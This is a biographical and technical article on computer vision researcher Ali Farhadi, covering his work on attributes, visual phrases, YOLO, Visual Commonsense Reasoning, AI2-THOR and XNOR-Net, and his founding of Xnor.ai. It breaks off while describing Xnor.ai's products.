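# Ali Farhadi's career, from computer vision research to Ai2 and Microsoft

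## Education and doctoral work on describing images

Ali Farhadi is a computer vision researcher and a professor at the University of Washington in Seattle. He co-founded the start-up Xnor.ai, worked at Apple after it bought the company, ran the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) for two and a half years and joined Microsoft in March 2026. His posts, with dates:

- 2011: doctorate in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign
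- until autumn 2012: postdoctoral fellow, Robotics Institute, Carnegie Mellon University
- from 2012: professor, University of Washington
- from 2015: head of the computer vision team at Ai2
- from 2017: co-founder of Xnor.ai, a company spun out of Ai2
- 2020 to 2023: machine learning at Apple
- July 2023 to March 2026: chief executive of Ai2
- from March 2026: Microsoft, as leader of its Superintelligence team by August

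Most of the dates up to 2023 come from *Ali Farhadi*, Ai2's biography of him. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* covered his move to Microsoft. He kept his professorship when he moved. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described him as the leader of the Superintelligence team.

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. Its stated mission is AI research and engineering for the common good.

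Computer vision is the part of AI that extracts information from images and video. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel, and the difficulty is getting from that grid to a statement like "there is a dog on the sofa". Object recognition means deciding which known category of thing an image shows. Object detection means finding each object in the image, drawing a box around it and naming it.

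Most vision programs learn these tasks from examples, and today they are nearly always neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does. During training, the computer repeatedly runs the network on images that people have labeled with the right answers, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

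Farhadi's best-known later work uses such networks, but the three doctoral papers below come from just before they became dominant in computer vision. In these papers, people designed the measurements that a program took from an image, such as counts of edge directions, and training determined the weights of a much simpler classifier that used those measurements.

### Tehran, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon

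Farhadi started in computer vision with Mehrdad Shahshahani at the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM) in Tehran, according to IPM's *Ali Farhadi, a Recipient of 2009 Google Fellowship* (2009). His own list of papers, on the University of Washington's *Publications* page, begins with three he wrote with Shahshahani between 2001 and 2003, on classification and detection, higher-order statistics in vision, and image segmentation (dividing a picture into meaningful regions). The IPM notice and the biographies from Illinois and Ai2 do not mention a first degree, so its subject and institution remain undocumented.

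At Illinois his adviser was David Forsyth. Their first joint papers, in 2006 and 2007, were about sign language, and the work on attributes later reused a technique from one of them. In 2009 Google chose Farhadi for one of its first thirteen doctoral fellowships, in computer vision image interpretation. He also kept up his connection with Tehran. IPM recorded a visit in December 2008, with lectures and joint work on two papers, and Mohammad Amin Sadeghi, his co-author on visual phrases, had posts at both Illinois and IPM. The Illinois CS alumni page *Ali Farhadi* lists him as the department's outstanding graduate student of 2010. He finished his doctorate in 2011 and went to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral fellow.

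### The objection to name tags

Farhadi's thesis, *Designing representational architectures in recognition* (2012), is an argument about what a recognition program should produce. He wrote that such a program usually learns a fixed set of categories from examples of each, then decides which of them a new image belongs to. Its output is a list of category names.

Farhadi thought this approach left out most of what an image shows. The tag "dog" is correct for a spotted dog asleep on a sofa, but it omits the spots, the sleeping and the sofa. The approach also fails on anything outside the list. In an example from one of the papers, a program that has learned "horse" and "person" can't sensibly describe a centaur. And nobody had shown that single objects were the right unit to recognise.

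Naming objects is a well-defined task with a clear score, which is arguably a large part of why the field could make progress on it. Describing a picture has no single right answer, so each of the thesis's proposals (attributes, sentences and visual phrases) needed new data and a new way to measure success.

### Attributes

A visual attribute is a describable property of an object, such as "furry" or "has wheels", that a vision system can learn to recognise. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues proposed making attributes central to recognition. Because different categories share attributes, a program that has learned to recognise fur from images of dogs and cats may also recognise it on a kind of animal it was not trained on.

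No existing dataset had the labels they needed, so they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to mark 64 attributes on objects from the twenty classes of PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard test collection. The part they used had about 12,000 labelled objects. The labels are somewhat inconsistent, and even the authors agreed with one another only 84.3% of the time. For testing, they collected twelve further classes from Yahoo image search, including wolf, goat, donkey, centaur, carriage and mug. They chose classes that resembled the PASCAL ones but combined the attributes differently.

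The method runs as follows:

1. A person has already drawn a box around the object. Inside it, the program counts colours, textures, edge directions and small recurring patterns, both over the whole box and in each of six cells. This gives 9,751 numbers.
2. For each attribute, the program looks within one class at a time for the few numbers that separate objects with the attribute from objects without it: cars with visible wheels from cars without, then the same for buses, and so on.
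3. It pools the numbers it selected and trains a single classifier for that attribute across all classes.
4. On a new object, it runs the classifiers and gets a list of attributes that are present or absent.
5. It compares that list with written descriptions of the candidate classes and picks the nearest.

Step 2 addresses a problem that is still common in machine learning. In the PASCAL images, nearly every wheel is on something metal, so a "wheel" classifier can do well by learning to detect metal, but it then fails on a wooden carriage. Comparing cars only with other cars removes this shortcut because they are all metal. The true correlation between wheels and metal was 0.71 in the PASCAL images but only 0.17 in the Yahoo images. On the Yahoo images, the wheel and metal predictions of classifiers trained on all 9,751 numbers still had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.28 for classifiers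 trained on the selected numbers.

Suppose now that the program has never seen a picture labelled "goat". Someone types in the description that Farhadi and colleagues used as their example: four-legged, has a face, has horns, has fur. A version cut down to five attributes, with some other classes filled in for illustration, looks like this:

| Class | Four legs | Face | Horns | Fur | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
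| Goat | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Wolf | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Donkey | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carriage | no | no | no | no | yes |

Given a photograph of a goat, the classifiers, which could have learned to detect horns from cows and fur from dogs, output yes, yes, yes, yes, no. This matches the goat row exactly but differs from the wolf row in one place and from the carriage row in all five, so the program labels the photograph "goat".

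This can go wrong in two ways. If the goat's horns are hard to make out against a dark background and the horn classifier misses them, the answers fit "wolf" perfectly. They also fit "donkey", because the wolf and donkey rows are identical, and better classifiers would not separate them. Both kinds of failure occurred in the real system. It read the handlebars of a road bike as horns. Cats and dogs could share all 64 attributes, and a simple classifier that worked from the human labels, with no image-reading errors, still told the PASCAL classes apart only 74% of the time.

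To get around this, the group added 1,000 attributes without names. Each is a learned split, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other, a technique from Farhadi's 2007 sign-language paper. These attributes help when there are some pictures to learn from, but a person typing in a description of a goat can't use them because they have no names.

Using only written descriptions, the system correctly named 32.5% of objects in new classes. Random guessing among the twelve classes would be right about 8% of the time, so the descriptions carried information. A program trained directly on the raw measurements needed about eight pictures per class to match the system's accuracy. Without the selection in step 2, accuracy was 25.2%.

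Attributes only slightly improved the naming of familiar objects, from 58.5% to 59.4%, and the authors wrote that they had little evidence of a benefit there. Attributes were more useful for other tasks. The system could report that an expected attribute was missing, such as an aeroplane's wing that was not visible, and 68.2% of its 752 such reports were correct. Its reports of unexpected attributes, such as skin on a dining table, were right less than half the time. Attributes also let the system learn new classes from about 40 pictures each as accurately as it could from almost 200 without them.

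At the same conference, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) also showed, in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, that a system with a layer of attributes could recognise classes for which it had no training images.

### Sentences for images

Attributes describe a single object inside a bounding box, but not what the object is doing or where. In *Every picture tells a story*, Farhadi, Hejrati and colleagues (2010) turned to describing images with whole sentences, reasoning that people describe pictures concisely and pick out what they find important.

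Their system did not compose anything. It computed a score for how well a given image and a given sentence fit each other, by way of a simple representation of meaning that both could share:

1. From the image, the program estimates a triplet: an object, an action and a scene. For a photograph of a rider in a meadow this might be "horse, ride, field".
2. From the sentence, it estimates a triplet of the same kind.
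3. It compares the two estimates, and the closer they are, the higher the score.
4. To describe an image, it scores the available sentences and attaches one that fits well. To illustrate a sentence, it scores the available images instead.

The sentences read naturally because people wrote them, but the system cannot write new ones. Its three slots also have no room for a second animal or the colour of the rider's coat. In his thesis, Farhadi called the results "promising", a more cautious word than he used for visual phrases.

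*Show and Tell* (2014), an early paper on captioning with neural networks, describes this work slightly differently, as a system that used templates to turn triplets into text. It also criticizes the systems of that period as heavily hand-designed and rigid in the text they produced, a fair criticism of the 2010 design whichever account is right. Current vision-language models generate a description piece by piece, using weights learned from very large collections of images and text, without a hand-made triplet or attribute list in between.

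### Visual phrases

To describe a photograph as "horse, ride, field", a program has to recognize the riding. The standard advice was to detect the person and the horse separately and then work out the relation between them, because a few object detectors can cover a huge number of combinations. In *Recognition Using Visual Phrases*, Sadeghi and Farhadi (2011) argued that this method doesn't account for how much objects change when they interact. People on horseback sit in a handful of postures, and the horse often hides one of the rider's legs. A detector trained on people standing upright may miss the rider, although riders look very much alike.

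Their alternative was the visual phrase: a combination such as "a person riding a horse", which the program detects as one unit. The steps were:

1. Sadeghi and Farhadi chose eight object classes and seventeen phrases, collected 2,769 images, mostly through Bing image search, and drew boxes around each object and each whole phrase.
2. They trained a detector for every phrase with a standard method, the deformable part model, which matches a template of the whole thing along with templates of parts that can shift a little. Each detector got at most 50 positive examples.
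3. On a new image, the program runs all the phrase and object detectors, which produces many overlapping and contradictory boxes.
4. A final stage, which they called decoding, settles which boxes to keep. For each box the program records the detector's confidence. It also records, for every category, the best-scoring box above, below and overlapping it, with that box's confidence, relative size and degree of overlap. A weighted sum of these numbers decides whether the box stays.

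Decoding uses each detector's results to correct the others'. A confident "person riding bicycle" detection raises the score of an uncertain bicycle detection nearby and lowers that of a false person detection. Because each box's numbers already include information about its neighbours, the program can decide on each box separately, which keeps the calculation fast and exact.

The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. For "person riding horse", the phrase detector scored 0.787, and the older method of combining separate person and horse detectors scored 0.262. For "horse and rider jumping", the scores were 0.870 and 0.035. The test setup favoured the older method, because its object detectors had thousands of training examples and the researchers used whichever of several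 ways of combining them did best on the test images.

The phrase method scored higher in fifteen of seventeen cases. It scored slightly lower on "bicycle next to car" (0.448 against 0.461), because a bicycle looks much the same whether or not there is a car beside it. It also scored lower on "dog jumping" (0.072 against 0.134), where neither method worked because jumping dogs take so many shapes.

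The test's negative images, those without the phrase, contained none of the objects involved, so the "person riding horse" detector never had to reject a picture of someone standing beside a horse. Its score of 0.787 shows that it could find riders, but is much weaker evidence that it could tell riding from standing nearby. The gains in ordinary object detection were smaller than the headline figures. Adding phrases to the decoding stage improved results for all eight object classes, but horses rose only from 0.440 to 0.485 and people from 0.297 to 0.302.

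Another problem is that the number of possible phrases grows very quickly as objects are added to the list. Sadeghi and Farhadi responded by pointing to machine translation, where systems also store whole phrases and only a small fraction of all possible word combinations are useful. Their seventeen phrases were too few to show whether the same is true of images, and they acknowledged that building a long enough list was still a challenge.

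According to the University of Washington's computer science department, the paper won the best student paper award at CVPR 2011, one of the field's main conferences, but Illinois CS lists an honourable mention for that year. The Washington department cited the award in May 2012, when it announced that Farhadi would join its faculty in the autumn.

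## Professor at the University of Washington and founder of Ai2's vision team

Farhadi has been on the University of Washington's faculty since autumn 2012. Illinois CS listed him as an associate professor in 2019, and his University of Washington page now lists him as a professor. His group there is the RAIVN Lab, whose papers range from robot navigation to making neural networks run more efficiently.

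In 2015 Farhadi also took a post at Ai2, in the same city. According to Ai2 (2023), he joined to start its computer vision team, later named PRIOR. Oren Etzioni was Ai2's chief executive at the time. Farhadi kept his university post and listed both employers on his papers, many of which he wrote with Ai2 staff and Washington students. By 2019 he was also a co-founder of Xnor.ai.

According to Ai2's biography, his work there focused on visual common sense and the role of actions in understanding images. The best-known result of these years was a much faster method for a more basic task, detecting objects.

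### Detecting objects in one pass

In 2015 most object detectors were classifiers that researchers had put to a second use. A classifier can tell whether a patch of an image shows a dog, so running it on enough patches will eventually find the dog. The deformable part model, which Farhadi had used for visual phrases, did this at evenly spaced positions across the whole image. R-CNN, a neural-network method, was more selective but had more stages:

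1. A program called Selective Search proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain something.
2. A neural network turns the contents of each box into a list of measurements.
3. A separate classifier scores each list.
4. Another model adjusts the edges of the boxes, and a last step removes duplicates.

Researchers had to tune each stage separately, and the process took more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced these stages with a single network that takes in the full image and outputs every box and label together. Joseph Redmon was Farhadi's graduate student. Ross Girshick, another of the four authors, had been the lead author on R-CNN.

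Their detector, YOLO, works like this:

1. The program resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre has to report that object.
2. For each cell, the network outputs two candidate boxes. Each box takes five numbers: the position of its centre (x and y), its width, its height and a confidence score.
3. The confidence score is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how well the box fits. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IOU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
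4. For each cell, the network also outputs one probability per class: if there is an object here, how likely is it to be a dog, a bus or a chair?
5. The program multiplies each box's confidence by each class probability, discards low scores and removes duplicate boxes.

The PASCAL test collection has 20 classes, so each cell needs 2 × 5 + 20 = 30 numbers. The full output is 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 numbers, which describe 98 boxes.

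Suppose a dog's centre is 200 pixels from the left edge of the image and 300 from the top. Each cell is 64 pixels wide, so the centre falls in the fourth column and fifth row, 0.125 of the way across that cell and 0.69 of the way down. If the dog is 180 pixels wide and 260 tall, the correct width and height for the box are 0.40 and 0.58 of the image's. With a confidence of 0.8 and a "dog" probability of 0.9, the box scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 as a dog. If its "cat" probability is 0.05, it scores 0.04 as a cat, and the program drops that label.

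Training minimises the squared differences between the network's predictions and the correct values. Most cells in most pictures are empty, and their errors would outweigh the rest and push every confidence score towards zero. Redmon and colleagues therefore multiplied errors in box position and size by 5 and confidence errors for empty boxes by 0.5. They also had the network predict the square roots of width and height, because an error of a few pixels matters more on a small box than on a large one.

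The table compares YOLO with its rivals on PASCAL VOC 2007. Accuracy is mean average precision (average precision averaged over the 20 classes), as a percentage. The YOLO paper defined real time as at least 30 frames per second.

| Detector | Accuracy | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model, faster version | 16.0 | 100 |
| Deformable part model, slower version | 26.1 | 30 |
| Fast YOLO (a smaller network) | 52.7 | 155 |
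| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 |
| Faster R-CNN, smaller network | 62.1 | 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, larger network | 73.2 | 7 |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 |

The two older real-time detectors came from Sadeghi, Farhadi's co-author on visual phrases, and Forsyth, his doctoral adviser. YOLO was trained on more data than those detectors, but this explains little of its 37-point lead in accuracy, since similar extra data improved Fast R-CNN by only a few points. In 2015, YOLO was about ten points less accurate than the best version of Faster R-CNN but ran six times as fast.

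YOLO also made different mistakes from Fast R-CNN. Most of its errors were badly placed boxes, and it struggled especially with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell could report only two boxes and one class. But it seldom mistook background for an object. Fast R-CNN did so almost three times as often, in 13.6% of its top detections, apparently because it classified each region without using the rest of the picture. Using YOLO to check Fast R-CNN's boxes raised Fast R-CNN's accuracy from 71.8% to 75.0%, whereas combining different versions of Fast R-CNN added at most 0.6 points.

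The researchers also trained detectors on photographs and tested how well they found people in Picasso's paintings. YOLO's average precision for people was 59.2% on photographs and 53.3% on the paintings, while R-CNN's fell from 54.2% to 10.4%. The researchers attributed the difference to R-CNN's use of Selective Search, which suits natural photographs, whereas YOLO learns the typical sizes, shapes and positions of objects, which paintings largely preserve.

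### Later versions and Redmon's withdrawal

Redmon and Farhadi wrote two more versions of YOLO together. YOLOv2, which they presented in 2017, reached 76.8% on the same PASCAL test at 67 frames per second, according to *Surveying You Only Look Once (YOLO) Multispectral Object Detection Advancements* (2024). It was both more accurate and faster than the older rivals.

The third version's results were less clear-cut. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) used a deeper network and predicted boxes at three scales, which helped with small objects. On COCO, a test collection with 80 classes, it scored 57.9% in 51 milliseconds per image, while a rival called RetinaNet scored 57.5% in 198 milliseconds. Those scores count a box as correct if its IOU with the true box is at least 0.5. On COCO's main measure, which averages over stricter thresholds up to 0.95, YOLOv3 scored 33.0% and the best RetinaNet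 40.8%. Redmon and Farhadi argue that the looser measure is good enough because people can hardly see the difference between an IOU of 0.3 and one of 0.5. In a joking rebuttal at the end of the paper, the writer admits to looking for a way to make a middling result seem better.

The paper's last section is about what people will do with such detectors. It says that many vision researchers work at Google and Facebook, and suggests that these companies will use the technology to harvest personal information. It names the military as the other big funder and mentions the killing of people with new technology. A footnote discloses that "the author" has funding from the Office of Naval Research and Google. The section concludes that researchers have a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and to look for ways to reduce it. Farhadi is listed as an author, but the introduction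 and closing remarks are probably in Redmon's voice, since they slip into the first person singular and joke about the writer's Twitter habit.

In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research "because I saw the impact my work was having", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He cited military applications and privacy. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had just asked authors to describe the wider effects of their work, and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for such reasons. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Grosse thought that predicting social effects was a job for specialists. Redmon replied that difficulty was a really bad reason for researchers not to think about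 those effects. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness, and others proposed that he move to medical imaging. Synced's account includes no reply from Farhadi.

Redmon's stated reason for leaving the field was his own part in the work, and his departure did not stop YOLO, whose code was public and free to copy. By June 2020 other developers were releasing new versions under the name, according to Import AI (2020). *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) still called YOLOv3 the most popular of the series, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) counts YOLO among the most widely used detectors in real-time applications, including self-driving cars, robotics and video surveillance.

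Redmon has since returned to vision research. His website describes him as a research scientist at Ai2 who works on machine learning for the environment. His project is OlmoEarth, a family of open models for Earth observation that Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) introduced while Farhadi was chief executive. Redmon and Farhadi co-wrote the technical report, *OlmoEarth*, with Zhang, Tseng and colleagues.

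### Visual common sense

Visual common sense is the ability to use general knowledge of the world to infer things a picture doesn't directly show, including people's intentions and what is likely to happen next. Recognition covers the visible objects, their attributes and their positions. Given a photograph of a restaurant table, a detector like YOLO can report people, plates and cups. A person looking at the same photograph also understands that one of the people is a waiter, that the customers have already ordered, and that a woman is pointing across the table to show who gets the pancakes.

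To measure the difference, Zellers, Bisk, Farhadi and a colleague built a test called Visual Commonsense Reasoning, described in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). It has 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes, and crowd workers wrote each question with a right answer and a reason for it. The system gets the image with the objects already boxed and labelled, so most of the recognition is done in advance. It picks one of four answers, then one of four reasons. In the main score, a question counts as correct only if both choices are right, so random guessing scores 6.25%.

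The hard part was finding good wrong answers. People who write them leave patterns that a program can exploit without looking at the question. Zellers and colleagues reused right answers instead, so that each one also appears as a wrong answer to three other questions. Seen alone, any answer then has a one in four chance of being right. To decide which answer *j* to reuse for question *i*, a program looks for the pairing with the highest total of

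log P_rel(question *i*, answer *j*) + λ log(1 − P_sim(answer *i*, answer *j*)).

The first term is high when the borrowed answer seems relevant to the question. The second penalises an answer that means the same as the right one, because that answer would also be correct. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The scores at release, in per cent, were:

| | Answer | Reason, given the right answer | Both |
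|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, a language model that saw no image | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C, the authors' own model | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| Humans | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

The protection against guessing worked, because BERT got only 27.7% of answers right when it saw the answers without the questions. With the questions but still no picture, it got more than half right, so a good part of the test measured knowledge of how people talk and behave. The human score also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers chose λ so that people would get over 90% of questions right.

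Systems took less than six years to match the human score. On the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 56.2% on the combined measure in March 2023, after seeing four examples. In July 2024 the system OV-Grounding reached 85.0%, the same as humans, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems from people. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) nevertheless maintains that vision models often lack common sense. Both can be true, because multiple-choice questions about film stills cover only a narrow part of what people infer from what they see.

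### Learning by acting

In *AI2-THOR*, Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) observed that vision models learned from still images and videos, whereas people also learn by handling things. A photograph of a closed microwave, for example, does not show what happens when someone pulls the door. They therefore built a simulated home in which a program can act. Farhadi was the last of the ten authors.

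The first full version had 120 rooms: kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms that 3D artists had modelled on photographs. Unlike in most earlier simulators, objects could change state. An agent, the learning program, could open the microwave, slice a loaf of bread or turn on a tap. The agent sent a command such as "move ahead" or "pick up object", and the simulator checked whether the action was possible. Opening the microwave failed, for instance, if it was out of reach. The simulator then worked out the physical result and sent back a new image and data on the objects' state, and the agent chose its next command.

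Learning by trial and error can take thousands of attempts. Real robots are slow and expensive, and they can damage themselves or their surroundings, while one ordinary computer could run 240 simulated actions per second. An agent trained this way might learn the quirks of the simulator and then fail in a real house, but some early evidence suggested that the training could transfer. In *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016) had used an early version of the simulator with 32 rooms to train an agent to find its way to a target. Kolve and colleagues reported that the trained model worked on a real robot after some further training.

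The 2017 paper presented hand-made rooms as an advantage because automatically generated ones could introduce biases. But artists can build only a limited number of rooms, and ProcTHOR, a 2022 successor that Farhadi also co-wrote, generated its houses automatically.

Farhadi was still arguing for this approach in February 2026. Young (2026), in *Approaching AI Like a Scientist*, reported on a lecture at Columbia University that Farhadi built around a video of a crow watching someone fish through a hole in the ice, and the question of what the crow understands. Farhadi argued that language models had learned by crawling the web, so an agent for the physical world might have to "crawl the world", and that THOR was a substitute for sending out millions of robots. He also objected to treating reasoning as only verbal, and suggested that an agent's path through a room as it completes a task could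 be a physical version of the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out. The comparison with language models was a later addition to the aim stated in 2017, which was to learn the way humans do.

### Awards

Farhadi's main awards from 2016 onwards were:

- 2016: best student paper at the AAAI conference, for work on what makes an image look abnormal
- 2016: the OpenCV People's Choice Award at CVPR, for YOLO
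- 2017: a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation and a Sloan Research Fellowship, both for researchers early in their careers
- 2017: a best paper honourable mention at CVPR, for the second version of YOLO
- 2018: an NVIDIA Pioneer Award, for a system that answers questions about a simulated room by exploring it
- 2022: an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, for ProcTHOR

Farhadi's own list on the University of Washington site includes his paper awards up to 2018, and the RAIVN Lab's list includes the one for ProcTHOR. The years of his CAREER award and fellowship come from Illinois CS. The Illinois CS page also lists a best paper award at CVPR in 2017, but his own list has an honourable mention for that year. Illinois CS probably swapped the 2017 award with the 2011 one for visual phrases.

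## Xnor.ai, its sale to Apple, and the Apple years

YOLO ran in real time on a powerful graphics card (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Phones, doorbells and security cameras had no chip that powerful. Farhadi and Redmon next worked on shrinking neural networks, starting in 2016, so that cheap devices could run them. This work led to a company, Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in January 2020.

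### On-device AI

On-device AI, also called edge AI, runs on the phone, camera or sensor itself and not on a remote server. When Xnor.ai launched, the usual arrangement was the reverse. To label a photo, Farhadi told GeekWire, a phone had to send it to GPU servers, which processed it and returned the label. The company and its backers claimed several advantages for doing the work locally:

- Privacy: photos and video can stay on the device.
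- Delay: the user doesn't wait for a server to reply, and the device works without an internet connection.
- Cost: the program runs on inexpensive hardware, and nobody has to pay for servers.
- Power: the battery lasts longer.

The claim about power is the least obvious, because a phone that labels its own photos avoids the energy of transmitting them but uses energy to run the network. It saves energy overall only if the network is small, and shrinking a network usually makes it less accurate.

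The networks of the time were far too big. AlexNet was the first neural network of its type to succeed on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of photograph. It had 61 million weights, took up 249 megabytes and needed 1.5 billion high-precision operations to classify one image, according to *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016).

### XNOR-Net

"XNOR-Net", a paper by Redmon, Farhadi, and Ai2's Mohammad Rastegari and Vicente Ordonez, proposed binary networks, whose weights, and sometimes inputs, can take only two values. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 needs one bit of storage instead of the usual 32.

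A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides across the image. Keeping only the signs of the weights would discard their size, so a filter with tiny weights would look the same as one with large weights. Rastegari and colleagues therefore also kept one number per filter, α, the average absolute value of its weights. They replaced the filter's weights W with αB, where B holds the signs of W.

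This is the best possible choice if the aim is to minimise the squared error between W and αB. For n weights, that error is

‖W − αB‖² = α²n − 2α(W·B) + W·W,

where W·B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first term contains n because every entry of B squares to 1. The last term is fixed. For any positive α, then, the best B is the one that makes W·B as large as possible, and that means giving each entry the sign of its weight. W·B is now the sum of the absolute weights, which we can call S. What remains to be minimised is α²n − 2αS, a parabola whose lowest point is at α = S/n, the mean absolute weight.

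A small example with W = (0.4, −0.2, 0.6, −0.8) and the input (1, −1, 1, 1):

1. The signs are B = (1, −1, 1, −1).
2. The mean absolute weight is α = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.5. The program now treats W as (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), a squared error of 0.20. With the signs alone, the error would be 1.20.
3. The signs of B and the input match in three of the four places, so m = 3.
4. Each match contributes +1 and each mismatch −1, so the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n = 2.
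5. Multiplying by α gives 1.0.

The true value is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. The approximation is far off because the one mismatch was at the largest weight, −0.8, which the program counted as −0.5. Choosing α and B this way minimises the error in the weights but doesn't guarantee a small error for every input.

Step 3 gave the method its name. An XNOR gate is a basic circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, the signs of W are 1010 and the input is 1011. XNOR turns these into 1110, and counting the ones gives m. An ordinary processor could do 64 of these comparisons in one tick of its clock, with no multiplication.

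Real inputs are not all +1 or −1, so the program reduces them to their signs too and gives each patch of the image its own scaling factor, β, calculated the same way as α.

Training has to make up for the lost precision. Rastegari and colleagues did not compress a finished network; they trained binary networks from scratch. The program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, and at each step it does the following:

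1. It converts the copy to signs and scaling factors.
2. It runs the binary network on some labelled images and measures the error.
3. It adjusts the full-precision copy slightly.

The copy is necessary because each adjustment is tiny. A weight of 0.03 may need several adjustments before it drops below zero, and a program that stored only signs would lose the ones made before then. The program can discard the copy when training ends.

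### Speed, memory and accuracy

Rastegari and colleagues tested two kinds of network. In the first, only the weights are binary. Multiplying by +1 or −1 is just adding or subtracting, which gives a modest gain in speed, or none on processors that multiply and add in a single step. In the second, the XNOR-Network, the inputs are binary too, so it can use the fast comparisons. The accuracy figures below are the percentage of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess was right:

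| | Ordinary network | Binary weights only | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 1 | about 1/32 | about 1/32 |
| Speed of the main operation | 1× | about 2× | about 58× |
| AlexNet accuracy | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 accuracy | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant accuracy | 71.3 | 65.5 | not reported |

A 32-fold saving would shrink AlexNet from 249 megabytes to about 8. With binary weights alone, AlexNet lost no accuracy on this measure, a result reported in the paper's abstract. ResNet-18, a newer and deeper network, lost 8.5 points even with binary weights alone. The 58-fold speed-up belongs to the other kind of network, which lost 12 points on AlexNet and 18 on ResNet-18. No network in the paper had both that speed-up and full accuracy.

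The 58-fold figure is for a single layer of a typical size, with 256 input channels and filters three pixels by three, and it excludes the time spent allocating and accessing memory. The theoretical speed-up for a layer with c channels and filters of N pixels is 64cN / (cN + 64), which comes to 62 for that layer but less than 3 for a layer with three channels and one-pixel filters. XNOR-Net kept its first and last layers in full precision because binary arithmetic would have saved little there.

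The improvement over earlier binary methods was large. With binary weights only, BinaryConnect scored 35.4% on AlexNet, 21 points lower than the new method. With binary inputs as well, BinaryNet scored 27.9%, 16 points lower. Much of the gain came from α. When the researchers had the network learn its scaling factors like any other parameter, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 46.2%. Removing the scaling factors for the inputs lowered accuracy by less than one point.

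The order of operations also affected accuracy. Networks of this type often include a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. If the values are all +1 or −1, the largest is nearly always +1, so pooling discards most of the information. Putting normalisation before the binary calculation and pooling after it raised accuracy from 30.3% to 44.2%.

Some language models have since used very low precision. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Microsoft researchers released in April 2025, restricts most of its weights to −1, 0 and 1.

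### From paper to company

In October 2016 Farhadi showed a New York Times reporter a $5 Raspberry Pi computer running the group's software, according to the University of Washington's *UW CSE and AI2 in the New York Times* (2016). Farhadi told Seattle Business that people had been writing to ask how they could use the technology and what a licence would involve. He and Rastegari were reluctant at first to start a company, but in early 2017 they spun Xnor.ai out of Ai2 with six employees and $2.6 million from Ai2 and Madrona Venture Group, a Seattle investment firm.

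Farhadi was chief executive and Rastegari chief technology officer, according to the company's launch announcement, *Xnor.ai Announces $2.6 Million in Seed Funding from Madrona, Allen Institute*. Oren Etzioni of Ai2 and Matt McIlwain of Madrona joined the board. In May 2018 Madrona led a second round of $12 million, which brought total funding to $14.6 million. Farhadi was still chief executive, according to Cosmic Log's *XNOR.ai raises $12M and unveils new AI tool* (2018).

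Later in 2018 Jon Gelsey took over as chief executive. Gelsey had previously run Auth0, which provides login systems. Farhadi became "CXO", in charge of engineering, with a plan to extend the technology beyond computer vision. The X stood for Xnor, which is why Illinois CS called him "Chief Xnor Officer" in 2019. Farhadi was chief executive only for Xnor.ai's first year or so, though GeekWire wrote in 2023 that he had led the company in that role. F-Prime Capital's *Jon Gelsey* lists Gelsey as Xnor.ai's chief executive before the sale.

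### Products

Xnor.ai's slogan was about putting AI everywhere, for everyone. The company had promised developers a self-serve platform by autumn 2018. The platform, AI2GO, came out in May 2019 with more than a hundred trained models for devices such as dashboard cameras and wearables, as the company announced in *Xnor Releases AI2GO* (2019). Developers could choose a model and add it to a product with a few lines of code, without training one or knowing much about AI.

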